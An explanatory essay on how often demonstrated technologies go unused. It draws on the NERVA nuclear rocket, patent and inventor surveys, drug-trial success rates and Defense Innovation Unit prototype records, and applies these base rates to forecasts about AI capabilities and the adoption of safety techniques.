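# How often demonstrated technologies never reach deployment, and what that implies for AI forecasts

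## What it means for a demonstrated technology to reach deployment

A demonstration is a public or documented showing that a technology performs its intended function, at whatever scale its developers state. Deployment is the first sustained use of that technology, for its purpose, by people outside the team that developed it. Many technologies that work in a demonstration reach deployment decades late, and some never do. The nuclear thermal rocket, which the United States developed and tested between 1955 and 1973, has not reached deployment.

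In such a rocket, a reactor replaces the combustion chamber. It heats liquid hydrogen, and the hot gas leaves through a nozzle. The US Atomic Energy Commission started work on the reactors in 1955 under the name Project Rover, and in 1961 NASA began a programme called NERVA to build a complete engine. Together the two programmes built and tested 22 reactors, according to the National Academies' *Space Nuclear Propulsion for Human Mars Exploration* (2021). One engine, XE-Prime, was close to the flight configuration and was started about 28 times during tests in 1969, according to Gerrish's *Nuclear Thermal Propulsion Ground Test History* (2014). Los Alamos National Laboratory, which did the early reactor work, says the programme achieved more than double the specific impulse (the thrust from each unit of propellant) of chemical rockets. Planners in 1969 intended to use the technology for a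 Mars mission in 1981. But funding priorities shifted, the government cancelled both programmes in 1973, and no complete engine of this kind has ever flown.

A forecaster who had watched XE-Prime run would have known that it worked, but would still have had to estimate how likely anyone was to use it, and by when. People now ask the same about AI. After a company shows that its newest model can do something, will it release the model, and will customers use it? After researchers show that a safety technique, meaning a method meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, works in tests, will developers adopt it? One place to start is the non-deployment rate, the share of a defined set of demonstrated technologies that nobody had deployed by a stated date. To calculate this rate or apply it to a new case, a forecaster first has to know what stage each technology had reached.

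### Stages and readiness levels

Development usually runs from a laboratory result to a prototype, then to a demonstration at roughly full scale, then to a pilot in which a few real users try the technology for a limited time. Deployment comes next, followed by diffusion, the spread of the deployed technology to a substantial share of its potential users. A technology can reach deployment quickly. Chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make some jet engines quieter, went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years, a pace that a NASA manager calls "almost meteoric" in the agency's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*.

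Engineers grade most of this path with technology readiness levels, or TRLs. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first version, which had seven levels, in 1974. NASA moved to nine in the 1990s, and the US Department of Defense endorsed the scale in 2001. The two agencies' definitions differ little. The examples for levels 2 to 7 below come from NASA's systems engineering rules, *NPR 7123.1D*, and the last column roughly matches the levels to the stages above.

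| Level | What the developers have | Example | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published basic principles | A paper with observations and equations | Laboratory result |
| 2 | A stated application, still speculative | Carbon nanotube composites for light space structures | Laboratory result |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Sample solar cells with improved welds, in a first thermal test | Laboratory result |
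| 4 | A rough assembly that works in a laboratory | A fibre-optic gyroscope measuring rotation about one axis | Prototype |
| 5 | A better assembly that works in a relevant environment | One-metre mirrors at 30 kelvin, for a six-metre telescope | Prototype |
| 6 | A high-fidelity prototype that works in a relevant environment | The Orion spacecraft's suit system, with people in the suits, in a vacuum chamber | Demonstration at scale |
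| 7 | A prototype that works in the operational environment | The Pathfinder rover on Mars | Demonstration at scale, or pilot |
| 8 | The final product, qualified by tests | A new component under test in its intended weapon system | Ready for deployment |
| 9 | The final product, successful in real missions | The space shuttle's fuel cells | Usually deployment |

Most disputes about a technology's readiness level are about the words "relevant" and "operational". The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) defines a relevant environment as a test setting that simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of real use. An operational environment is the setting where the technology will be used, such as an aircraft, a vehicle or space. To go from level 6 to level 7, developers must therefore test a near-final prototype in the real setting instead of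 a simulated one. NERVA was cancelled before this step. *Raising Nuclear Thermal Propulsion (NTP) Technology Readiness Above 3* puts it at level 6 at the time, with a prototype flight engine in preparation. NASA's one-page table, *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, has "operational environment" in its heading for level 6 where the agency's rules have "relevant", so a forecaster who graded by that heading would put NERVA a level too low.

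The Department of Defense also warns evaluators that one or a few demonstrations under the most favourable conditions are not enough. Evaluators need data, or accepted theory, covering the full range of intended uses, which a staged public demonstration often won't provide. The department describes the levels separately for software. A stand-alone prototype that solves a synthetic full-scale problem supports level 4, experiments with realistic problems support level 5, and level 7 requires a prototype well integrated with operational systems. On that reading, an AI model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) supports about level 4 or 5, however high the score is, while a trial inside a working hospital's records system would support about level 7.

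A technology with a high technology readiness level (TRL) may still never be deployed, because TRLs measure maturity and a mature technology can lack a buyer. Officials of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that pays companies to build prototypes from commercial technology, told congressional auditors that a programme office may have trouble securing long-term funding even when a prototype works. The resulting audit, GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), lists the unit's expected time frame for building a prototype, 12 to 24 months, but gives none for the move into production.

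A technology's readiness can also fall. Almost all of the Rover and NERVA infrastructure is gone, and the newer reactor fuels were only at about readiness level 3 when NASA returned to nuclear thermal propulsion. *Considerations for Nuclear Thermal Propulsion Reactor Technology Readiness Level Advancement* (Palomares, Werner and colleagues, 2022) explains why the old results do not carry over. Missions now need hotter and longer-lived reactors, some of the old feedstocks and fabrication methods may no longer exist, and US policy steers designers away from the highly enriched uranium used in the 1960s.

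Level 9 is not quite the same as deployment either. A technology can reach it through a successful mission by the developers' own agency, while deployment requires sustained use by outsiders. The line between demonstration and deployment is sometimes hard to draw. NASA flew a robotic leak detector to the International Space Station as a level 7 demonstration, and the same unit later helped operators find the likely source of an ammonia leak. The scale does not cover diffusion.

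### The outside view and the inside view

Someone estimating the nuclear rocket's chances in 1969 could have reasoned from the details of the project. The engine restarted reliably, no chemical rocket matched it, and a Mars mission would benefit from it, but NASA's *Rocket Systems Area*, a history of the agency's test sites, records that NERVA's funding was already falling in the late 1960s. This kind of reasoning is called the inside view. The outside view sets the details aside at first and starts from the share of similar technologies, called the reference class, that went into use after getting this far. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew this distinction because they worried that people who use only the inside view fail to allow for obstacles they have not thought of.

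The attempt to revive the nuclear rocket is a fair example of the worry. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the DRACO project to develop and demonstrate a nuclear thermal engine, and analysis at the time favoured the technology for several kinds of mission. DARPA abandoned the project five years later. In Breaking Defense's *DARPA’s DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more* (2025), the agency's deputy director, Rob McHenry, says the main reason was a steep fall in launch costs. When launching more propellant is cheap, an engine that needs less of it takes a very long time to recoup its development cost. Studying the reactor would not have revealed this problem. A base rate reflects such causes even if nobody identifies them, but it cannot show whether the present case differs from past ones.

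The bigger practical difficulty is that every case belongs to several reference classes at once, and they have different rates. Suppose an American agency announces a new nuclear thermal rocket programme tomorrow, and the question is whether it will fly an engine within ten years. With so few precedents a common device is Laplace's rule of succession, which turns *s* successes in *n* cases into an estimate of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so that a record of zero does not produce a forecast of zero. Three candidate classes are:

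- Earlier American programmes in nuclear thermal propulsion. Rover/NERVA, the later Space Nuclear Thermal Propulsion programme and DRACO make three, and none flew. The rule gives 1/5, or 20%.
- Decades in which the United States launched any reactor into orbit. It has done so once, 61 years ago by the count in Aviation Week's *Space Nuclear Ambitions Face A Defining Test*. The six decades since then make zero of six, and the rule gives 1/8, or about 13%.
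- Defense Innovation Unit projects with a completed prototype, about half of which led to a production award. That gives roughly 50%.

The 50% rate is the easiest to discard because it covers projects that had already finished a prototype, while a newly announced programme has built nothing. There is no similarly clear reason to choose between 13% and 20%, and both are based on very few cases. It seems best to choose reference classes by the stage reached and by who decides and pays, and to use the whole range of rates in the forecast. It also seems best to write the classes down before working out the rates, so that forecasters can't pick the class that gives the answer they want.

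On 24 November NASA (2026) announced that it had settled key elements of SR-1 Freedom, a reactor-powered spacecraft. This is good reason to raise one's estimate that another American reactor will reach orbit. But SR-1 Freedom will demonstrate nuclear electric propulsion, in which the reactor makes electricity to drive the thrusters, and McHenry too thinks this is probably the better long-term choice. The news should, if anything, lower one's estimate that a nuclear thermal engine will reach orbit.

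A common argument in AI forecasting uses past predictions as a reference class and holds that, because researchers predicted human-level machines too soon, such predictions should be discounted today. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original predictions and found too little evidence to support this argument. The hype seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, some of the famous predictions are more modest in context, and about 70% of the forecasts in one collection come from three categories of people. Forecasters in a tight-knit group are likely to share assumptions, so their forecasts should not be counted as fully independent cases.

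### Writing a question that can be settled

Some old predictions were easy to check. In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, and by 1967 that had proved wrong. In the same talk he said that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future", which nobody can check because it gives no date. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, once said the progress he had in mind would take five to 500 years, a range so wide that his prediction is hardly easier to check.

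A question about deployment can be settled only if it specifies the technology, what counts as demonstrating it, who must be using it and by what date. It should also specify the record that will be used to settle it.

A question about deployment has to specify the version of the technology, because a successor may count as something new. NASA would put a major improvement to a working fuel cell back at technology readiness level 1 while the original stayed at 9. The question also needs a standard, with a number and a setting. Pewee, one of the NERVA reactors, reached conditions that correspond to a specific impulse of about 875 seconds, and XE-Prime reached 710, but the Mars missions NASA now studies call for 900 or more. These tests would therefore meet a standard of 700 seconds but not one of 900. Finally, the question has to specify the users, because counting the developer's own staff,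 paying customers or a stated share of a profession changes the question.

Take the claim "this will never leave the lab", and suppose that a sceptic made it about the nuclear thermal rocket in 1965. It could mean any of these:

1. Will an engine in near-flight configuration run under power on a test stand by the end of 1969? Yes, XE-Prime did.
2. Will a nuclear thermal engine propel a spacecraft by the end of 1981, the year set for the Mars mission? No.
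3. Will an operator outside the development team have used such engines on at least two missions by the end of 2035? This is still open, though the record above makes it unlikely.

The sceptic was wrong on the first, right on the second, and cannot yet collect on the third.

No date can prove the "never" in the original claim, and the measured non-deployment rate also changes with the date. GAO reports that developers finished two prototypes of a small underwater drone for the US Navy in 2019. If a production contract counts as deployment, the non-deployment rate was 100% at the end of 2022 and 50% a year later, because one prototype had moved to a production contract. The other was still eligible for one, so its outcome was undecided, a problem statisticians call censoring. The never-rate, the share of technologies that would stay unused however long one waited, can only be estimated.

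### Three questions about AI

Claims about the future of AI often merge three events. First, a system achieves a capability to a stated standard. Then a company that has demonstrated the capability releases it to people outside the company. Finally, the capability spreads to a substantial share of those who could use it.

In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work that a man can do, but he distinguished this technical capability from widespread use. He expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as face-to-face service and work in rough physical surroundings, and so to go on doing them. People usually quote only part of this passage, and Muehlhauser points out that the full prediction is much less sweeping than its reputation.

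For a forecast the three events multiply:

P(spread) = P(achieved) × P(released, if achieved) × P(spread, if released)

With invented probabilities of 90% for demonstration, 60% for release and 50% for spread, the chance of wide use by the chosen date is 27%. Most of the doubt is about release and spread, though a reader may take the 27% as doubt about what AI can do. If the company then demonstrates the capability, the first probability becomes 100%, but the forecast rises only to 30%. All three probabilities have to refer to the same closing date. A later demonstration leaves less time for release and spread, so those two probabilities should shrink as the demonstration slips.

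A company may make sustained internal use of a model it never releases, and the model may do a great deal of work there. Questions about the effects of a capability therefore need separate wording for internal use and for release. Similarly, a safety technique that works in tests may never be built into its inventors' products or adopted by other developers. The record of unused technologies is evidence about what happens after a demonstration, not about whether a capability will be achieved or a technique will work.

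## How often working technologies go unused: recorded rates by field

Nobody keeps a general register of what became of demonstrated technologies, so forecasters have to use counts that economists, medical researchers and drug-industry analysts made for other purposes. In those counts, the share of cases counted as reaching use ranges from about 1% to 92%. Much of this spread comes from differences in how developed the technologies were when the count began and in what the researchers accepted as success. They usually accepted a market launch or a regulator's approval, either of which can come before any sustained use, so the shares tend to overstate deployment.

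### Independent inventors

Independent inventors rarely get a product to market. In *Basic statistics on the success rate and profits for independent inventors*, Åstebro (1998) surveyed 1,095 of them in Canada and found that 6.5% of their inventions had reached the market. He estimates that inventions from established firms are four to eight times as likely to do so, which implies a rate of 26% to 52%. *The Return to Independent Invention*, which examines 1,091 inventions by independent inventors, gives a rate similar to the survey's, at 7% to 9%.

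Both figures include inventions whether or not they worked. Åstebro's respondents had probably been clients of the Canadian Industrial Innovation Centre, which sold evaluations to inventors considering commercialization. The centre charged 262 Canadian dollars for an evaluation in 1995 and evaluated more than 11,000 inventions in 20 years, according to *The Social Rate of Return to Canada's Inventor's Assistance Program*. These inventors may have had anything from a sketch to a working prototype. Some of the 93.5% of inventions that stayed off the market presumably did so because they did not work, but the survey does not show which ones.

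Of the 75 inventions in *The Return to Independent Invention* that reached the market, 60% lost money for their inventors, while six returned more than 1,400%. Because all 75 were launched, a forecaster predicting deployment should count the loss-makers as successes if people kept using them.

Forecasters may do better by looking at the details of each invention. *Key Success Factors for Technological Entrepreneurs' R&D Projects* tested 36 characteristics on 561 early-stage projects. The four best predictors of whether a project would reach the market were expected profit, technological opportunity, development risk, and how well the inventor could keep imitators from taking the returns. The resulting model was right 80.9% of the time on projects it had not been fitted to, and it beat the forecasts of R&D managers and venture capitalists. However, accuracy alone is a poor test when failure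 is this common, since someone who predicted failure for every invention in Åstebro's survey would have been right 93.5% of the time.

### Patents

Patents offer larger samples, but a patent is weak evidence that a technology works, because the applicant normally does not have to demonstrate that it does. The application only has to describe the invention well enough for a specialist to make it.

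Walsh, Lee and Jung (2016), in *Win, lose or draw?*, surveyed US inventors about triadic patents, which cover the same invention in the United States, Europe and Japan. Owners had commercialized 55% of them. Another 17% were unused and held at least partly to block rivals, including 3% held only for that purpose. The remaining 28% were unused and had no blocking motive. Protection in three places is expensive, and owners are more likely to pay for it when they expect to sell something, so 55% is probably well above the rate for ordinary patents. Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues (2016), in *Used, blocking and sleeping patents*, also found that owners neither used nor traded a substantial share of European patent applications from 2003 to 2005.

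A much lower figure comes from patents produced under the US Defense Department's contracts with small businesses. In *A new approach to measuring invention commercialization*, Bottai, de Rassenfosse and Raiteri (2025) searched company websites for these patents' numbers, looking for pages that tie a patent to a product, such as brochures or the lists of patents that firms post to give notice of their rights. They found such pages for 21.5% of 2,896 patents filed between 1984 and 2019, compared with 18.5% of similar patents without this funding.

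The 21.5% includes patents with only an indirect link to a product. Only 7.8% of the patents directly protected a product, as one of iRobot's does for its floor-mopping robots. The others were cited by a later patent that protected a product. For example, a 1997 patent by Noise Removal Systems, whose work the Army had funded, counts because a patent protecting Bose's noise-cancelling headphones cited it. Such a citation is good evidence that the research was useful to someone, but not that anyone deployed the original invention, so 7.8% is closer to the base rate a forecaster needs. That figure is a minimum, because the search misses products whose makers do not list their patents online. Also, for about 40% of the indirectly linked patents, the citing patent belonged to the same company, which may have been improving its own invention.

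The National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026) cites the 21.5% figure as evidence that many patented inventions are never commercialized, but "never" is too strong because the newest patents had only had a few years to find a use. The board's caution that patents do not represent inventions in general is sounder. American companies rate secrecy above patents as protection, so many valuable inventions are not counted. Firms also take out patents to block competitors, bargain with them or impress investors.

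The measured rate can depend as much on how researchers look for a product as on the sample. Bottai and colleagues mention earlier National Academies assessments of the same defence programme, which used surveys and case studies and linked nearly half of its Phase II projects to sales. Phase II is a development award of up to about $1 million that follows a small feasibility study, so these projects were further along than the average patent. One project can also produce several patents, the companies reported their own sales, and the Defense Department was sometimes the customer. A forecaster who saw only the 7.8% figure would judge the programme very differently from one who saw only the figure of nearly half.

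### Industrial research projects

The economist Edwin Mansfield studied what happened to projects inside large companies, and he separated three hurdles that most other counts run together. In Mansfield's *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations* (1996), the probability that a project succeeds economically is a product:

P(economic success) = P(technical success) × P(commercialization, if technically successful) × P(economic success, if commercialized)

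For a technology that already works, the first factor is 100%. Deployment then depends only on the second factor, because a product can go on sale and be used without ever repaying its cost.

The averages usually quoted from Mansfield's research come from a 1975 article he wrote with Samuel Wagner. *The V-Shaped Value Evolution of R&D Projects* (Lint and Pennings, 2002) reports them as follows: about 43% of new technologies failed during R&D and about half of the remaining 57% failed afterwards, leaving roughly 28% as economic successes. The later failures include both technologies that the company never launched and products that it launched without success, so between 28% and 57% of all projects reached the market. That is at least about half of the technologies that worked.

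A later study of one company splits the two kinds of failure. Osawa and Miyazaki (2005), in *An Analysis of R&D Project Performance from Research to Commercialization*, followed projects at Sumitomo Electric, a Japanese manufacturer, from 1997 to 2002, leaving out those still at the exploratory stage. They used three definitions:

- Technology transfer: the technology reached a commercial level and a business unit took it over. This happened to 56% of the completed projects.
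- Commercialization: the unit marketed a product and made some sales, not counting samples. This happened to 73% of the transferred projects, or 41% of all projects.
- Commercial success: within five years the product passed set targets for sales and profit. This happened to 57% of the commercialized projects, or 24% of all projects.

The 73% leaves out technologies that worked but were dropped before transfer, so it probably overstates the rate at which working technologies reach customers. Osawa and Miyazaki attribute 42% of the failures before transfer to the market and 49% to technical problems, and a third of the technical failures were products that could not be made cheaply enough. If every project stopped by the market would have worked, then 100 projects would produce about 74 working technologies instead of 56, and the 41 that reached customers would be 55% of them. If the projects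 that failed only on cost also count as working, the share falls to 50%. Both adjustments are generous, since a company that abandons a project for lack of demand may never find out whether the technology would have worked. The true rate at Sumitomo was therefore probably between 50% and 73%.

The rate is similar for inventions that companies license from universities. *Appropriability and Commercialization* (Dechenaux et al., 2008) cites a survey of licensees in which half of all commercialization attempts failed, and 47% of those failures were technical. Excluding the technical failures leaves 76 or 77 of every 100 attempts, of which 50, or about 65%, succeeded.

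Companies could have sold some of the working technologies they left unused. Mansfield asked executives at 18 firms what would have happened if their marketing and production departments had made proper use of R&D results. The executives estimated that the percentage of projects that succeeded economically would have risen by about half. R&D executives had a reason to give this answer, but their colleagues in other departments seemed to agree.

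In Mansfield's data, one drug laboratory had recorded its initial estimates of the probability of technical completion for 79 projects. The estimates averaged 81%, close to the 76% of projects that were completed. The laboratory was much worse at identifying which projects would succeed. Predictions based on its estimates were wrong in about 30% of cases, compared with 36% expected by chance. It was also too pessimistic about small technical advances and too optimistic about medium and large ones.

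### Biomedical findings and drugs

Medicine has the best records of what happens between a laboratory result and routine use. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, collected 101 articles that six leading basic science journals had published between 1979 and 1983. Each article stated clearly that its technology held new promise for treating or preventing disease. By October 2002, about two decades later:

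- 27 of the technologies had gone through at least one published randomized trial
- 19 had at least one trial with a favourable result
- 5 had a licence for clinical use
- 1 was in extensive use for its licensed purpose

The deployment rate is therefore 5% if a licence counts and 1% if only extensive use does. Most of the technologies were lost before any demonstration in people, since 74 of the 101 never reached a randomized trial. If all five licensed technologies were among the 19 with a favourable trial, the licensing rate after a favourable trial is 26%, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 49%. Technologies with no published human study after 10 to 12 years were unlikely to get one later. Industry involvement in the original research was the best predictor of human testing, and having an author with an industry affiliation sped up the process about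 eightfold.

Drug companies start counting later, when a compound enters human trials. Phase I mainly checks safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase III tests it in larger groups. After that the company files for approval. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the success rate of each step for 2014 to 2023, using data from the research firm Citeline. A drug's chance of approval from any starting point is the product of the steps that remain:

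| Starting point | Chance of passing this step | Chance of reaching the market from here |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47% | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 28% | 14% |
| Phase III | 55% | 51% |
| Filing for approval | 92% | 92% |

The 6.7% in the first row is the wrong rate for a technology already shown to work, though people often use it as a general rate for new technology. A drug entering Phase I has not yet worked in a patient, and the trials test whether it can. Of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I, about 93 fail, fewer than one of them after filing. Most fail because they turn out to be unsafe or not effective enough, though Norstella notes that companies also discontinue drugs because rivals have crowded the market. For a technology with a convincing demonstration behind it, the 92% rate for drugs that reach filing is a closer estimate. It is probably still too high, because a company that files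 has already paid for the large trials and intends to sell the drug.

The overall rate also varies with the period and the unit of counting. Phase I success was above 75% in 2006–08 and has since dropped below 40%. Using 40% instead of the ten-year average of 47% would by itself lower the overall rate to 5.7%. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) reports an average rate of 14.3% across 18 large companies. Each company's rate is the number of its new drugs approved between 2006 and 2022 divided by the number of active ingredients it had in trials. The rates ranged from 8% (AbbVie) to 23% (Amgen). Pooling all 274 approvals and 2,092 ingredients gives a lower rate, 13.1%, because some of the companies with the most ingredients had below-average rates. This method counts an ingredient once however many diseases the company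 tests it against, whereas counts of development programmes can include the same drug several times. The earlier estimates the paper reviews range from under 7% to over 25%.

### Two weak sources

Gartner, a research company, has published a yearly "hype cycle" since 1995, a chart that places emerging technologies on a curve from first excitement through disappointment to routine use. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany traced what became of the technologies on these charts. His review is more useful as a source of cases to look up than as a base rate, even though the charts were drawn up in advance and cover many fields. A place on the chart reflects attention, and Gartner did not require a demonstration. Technologies also left the chart for different reasons. Among Mullany's examples from 1995, object-oriented programming became too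 common to remark on, while people stopped talking about "emergent computing". A count of names that disappeared would group these two together. Speech recognition, on the same chart, took decades longer to mature than expected, so a count made too early would have included it as well.

The claim that 80 to 90% of new products fail is weaker still. It usually comes without a sample, a date or a definition of failure. *Why 95% of Inventions Fail + Free GOAT Calculator*, a typical version from For Sale By Inventor, promotes a tool for inventors. It gives failure rates of 95% for new products and 89% for patents, and credits them to Harvard Business Review and US patent office statistics without identifying a study. Figures of this size are right for some groups, such as independent inventors' ideas or drugs entering Phase I, but far too high for others. At Sumitomo, 39% of launched products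 failed commercially, and even these failures had reached the market. A reader would need to know which group the claim describes before using it, and that group's own record would be a better source.

### How much a stronger demonstration adds

In these records, technologies with stronger evidence that they worked when the count began generally reached use more often. The rate was 5% for laboratory findings with medical promise, 41% for Sumitomo's projects, and 92% for drugs at the filing stage. This seems to be the most useful pattern in the data, but it is easy to overrate.

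Success rates rise at later stages partly because of how they are calculated. Every approved drug in a phase-by-phase count has passed the earlier phases, so the approval rate measured from Phase III cannot be lower than the rate measured from Phase I. The records are useful for measuring how large the rise is and how many working technologies still go unused at the end. Comparisons across fields avoid this problem but have another, because patents, drugs and floor-mopping robots face different buyers and regulators.

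Bottai and colleagues compared each group of defence patents with private patents of the same technical class and year, which makes the test somewhat fairer. Patents from basic research contracts were no more likely than the matching private patents to lead to a product. Patents from development contracts, which fund work much closer to a finished system, were clearly more likely to, as were Phase II projects. Projects that stopped at Phase I showed no advantage. These results fit the pattern of later-stage work reaching use more often, although the agencies may have picked projects that would have sold anyway.

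Strongly demonstrated technologies also tend to have a party committed to selling or using them. The 73% at Sumitomo covers projects that a business unit had already taken over. A drug company that files for approval wants to sell the drug. Many of the Defense Innovation Unit's completed prototypes had no committed buyer, and neither did the nuclear thermal rocket. A forecaster should therefore ask both what the demonstration showed and who has agreed to pay for the next step.

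Suppose a manufacturer's new industrial sensor has met its specification in a pilot plant, and a forecaster wants to estimate whether customers will be buying it in a few years. The 6.5% for independent inventors and the 6.7% for drugs both include many things that never worked, so neither applies. The Sumitomo and university figures give a deployment rate of about 50% to 73%, or a non-deployment rate of 27% to 50%. If a business unit has already taken the sensor over, a deployment estimate near 73% is reasonable. If not, 50% is a better starting point, though it may be too high. If the sensor had worked only on a laboratory bench, the forecaster would start from the 41% for all Sumitomo projects, or lower if no company had yet chosen to develop it.

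The table lists the main counts roughly in order of how much had been demonstrated at the start.

| Source and sample | Demonstrated at the start | Counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues: 101 findings from 1979–83, followed to 2002 | A laboratory result with stated medical promise | Licence; extensive use | 5%; 1% |
| Åstebro: 1,095 independent inventors, published 1998 | An invention, to no set standard | Reached the market | 6.5% |
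| Bottai and colleagues: 2,896 defence-funded patents, 1984–2019 | A patentable invention from a research contract | Protects a product; or a citing patent does | 7.8%; 21.5% with citing patents |
| Walsh and colleagues: triadic patents, published 2016 | An invention worth patenting in three regions | Commercialized | 55% |
| Norstella: drugs entering Phase I, 2014–23 | Promise in laboratory and animal tests | Reached the market | 6.7% |
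| Lint and Pennings, citing Mansfield and Wagner: industrial projects, published 1975 | A project that a company chose to fund | Economic success | About 28% |
| Osawa and Miyazaki: Sumitomo projects, 1997–2002 | A project past the exploratory stage | Sales beyond samples | 41% |
| Dechenaux and colleagues, citing a survey of licensees | A university invention that a company chose to license | Successful commercialization | 50% |
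| Norstella: drugs entering Phase III, 2014–23 | Signs in patients that the drug works | Reached the market | 51% |
| Defense Innovation Unit projects | A completed prototype | Production award | About 50% |
| Osawa and Miyazaki: transferred projects only | A technology at a commercial level, with a business unit in charge | Sales beyond samples | 73% |
| Norstella: drugs at filing, 2014–23 | Safety and effect in large trials | Reached the market | 92% |

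## Correcting a rate for its denominator, for delay and for rival developers

The rate of about 50% for the Defense Innovation Unit's projects falls to 14% if one counts agreements with companies instead. Both figures are correct. People who publish a rate choose what to count, and when to stop counting, for their own purposes, so a forecaster usually has to correct the rate before using it.

### Agreements, projects and contracts

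From fiscal year 2016 through 2023, the unit signed 450 agreements with companies to build prototypes, and 62 of them (14%) led to production contracts. The unit reports that 51% moved to production. GAO describes this figure as a share of "completed prototypes" in the summary of its audit, but as a share of projects with at least one completed prototype agreement in the body. A project can have several agreements because the unit often pays several companies to work on the same problem.

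The wording in the body is probably correct. If 62 were 51% of completed prototypes, companies would have completed only about 122 by September 2023. But the unit had signed 279 agreements by September 2021, and a prototype took 13 months on average, so the actual number was probably much higher. GAO nevertheless repeats the looser wording on its web page, and a GAO analyst used it in a conference paper. The Defense Innovation Unit's *FY 2023 Annual Report* gives the 51% with no denominator.

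GAO examined six projects closely, and their status in November 2024 shows how far apart the two counts can be:

| Project | Prototype agreements | Production contracts reported |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting interference with satellite navigation | 4 | 0 |
| Linking government and commercial space networks | 9 | 0 |
| Small underwater drone | 2 | 1 |
| Data on cyber threats | 4 | 3 |
| Open-source data for troops | 1 | 1 |
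| Blended-wing aircraft | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 5 |

Five of 22 agreements (23%) led to production, but three of the six projects (50%) did. GAO chose mostly expensive projects, so neither figure applies to the whole programme.

The rate per agreement is low partly by design. According to *Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) 101* (Olson, 2026), one to five companies usually build prototypes for a project, and one or two go on to supply the military. If the unit pays three companies and the military buys from one, the rate per agreement is 33% even though the military got what it wanted. That rate is the right one for an investor in one of the three companies, but predicting whether the military will use this kind of technology requires the rate per project.

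When a source gives both a percentage and raw counts, a forecaster can check whether they fit. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Annual Report 2020*, 43% of "our projects to date" had produced at least one prototype that went into production. The unit had started 95 projects, but only 26 prototypes had gone into production. Since 26 is 43% of about 60, the denominator can be no larger than that, so the unit must have left out many projects that were still running.

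The numerator needs checking too. The unit counts a "transition" when a prototype leads to a production or service contract, which doesn't mean the technology is in use yet. In the 2020 report, it defines fielding separately as the use of a technology in an operational setting, but the rate it publishes is for transitions. The contracts also vary greatly in size. Acquisition Talk's *Highlights from Defense Innovation Unit's 2021 annual report* (2022) lists one worth up to $14 million and another worth up to $164 million, and each counts as one transition.

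The count can also leave out technologies that are in use. Officials said three of the four prototypes for detecting interference with satellite navigation were supplying data for operations in several organizations, but GAO lists no production contract for them. Including these three would raise the rate from 50% to 67% for the six projects and from 23% to 36% per agreement.

In testimony to Congress, the unit's current director proposed a stricter standard, calling combat power in the hands of troops "the only measure of transition that matters" (West, 2026, *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*). He gives no rate on this standard, and any rate the unit later publishes on it would not be comparable with the earlier figures.

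Nobody knows the numerator, total follow-on production, for the Defense Department as a whole. The department committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements of this type in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The department tracks follow-on production when officials use the same type of agreement, which came to $2 billion that year, but not when they switch to a standard contract. Officials planned to switch for ten of the 18 weapon systems that GAO examined. Dividing $2 billion by $16 billion would give 12%, but this figure would leave out much of the production and compare one year's prototypes with production that followed from earlier ones.

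### Cases that are still undecided

The unit's first long-term figures, which covered June 2016 to March 2019, looked much worse than the later ones. Federal News Network's *Failure is an option for DoD's experimental agency, but how much?* reports that 10 of 43 completed projects (23%) had moved to production, 13 had failed, and 20 were still eligible for a contract. These "projects" seem to be single agreements, since the unit counted only 36 completed projects at the end of 2020, so the 23% probably doesn't count the same thing as the later rates.

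The 20 undecided cases are censored, so the final rate could be anywhere from 23%, if none of them ever gets a contract, to 70%, if all of them do. Leaving them out gives 10 of 23, or 43%, which is a fair estimate only if the undecided cases turn out like the decided ones. The 43% may be too high, because the easiest sales tend to come first.

Gina Colarelli O'Connor, an innovation researcher quoted in the article, thought the 23% was close to industry's record, citing a rule of thumb that about one in three prototypes goes on to test markets. The comparison treats all 20 undecided cases as failures. Depending on how those cases turn out, the final rate could be anywhere from 23% to 70%, so the early count can't show whether the unit was doing better or worse than industry.

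Young cases also explain why two rates for the same programme can move differently. The figures below come from the Defense Innovation Unit's *Annual Report FY 2022* (2023), the following year's report, and testimony by the unit's then director, Beck (2024), in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*.

| End of September | Agreements signed | Transitions | Share of agreements | Rate the unit reported |
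|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 279 | 35 | 12.5% | 41% |
| 2022 | 360 | 52 | 14.4% | 47% |
| 2023 | 450 | 62 | 13.8% | 51% |
| 2024 | 531 | 75 | 14.1% | 56% |

The reported rate rose by 15 percentage points, while the share of agreements that led to a transition hardly changed. Every year the unit signed 80 or 90 new agreements, which entered the denominator immediately but could rarely produce a contract within the year. A rough correction is to divide the 75 transitions by only the 360 agreements that were at least two years old, meaning those signed by September 2022, which gives 21%. This is slightly too high, because a few of the 75 probably came from newer agreements. It suggests that the inclusion of recent agreements explains only part of the gap between 14% and 56%, and that the number of companies per project explains much of the rest.

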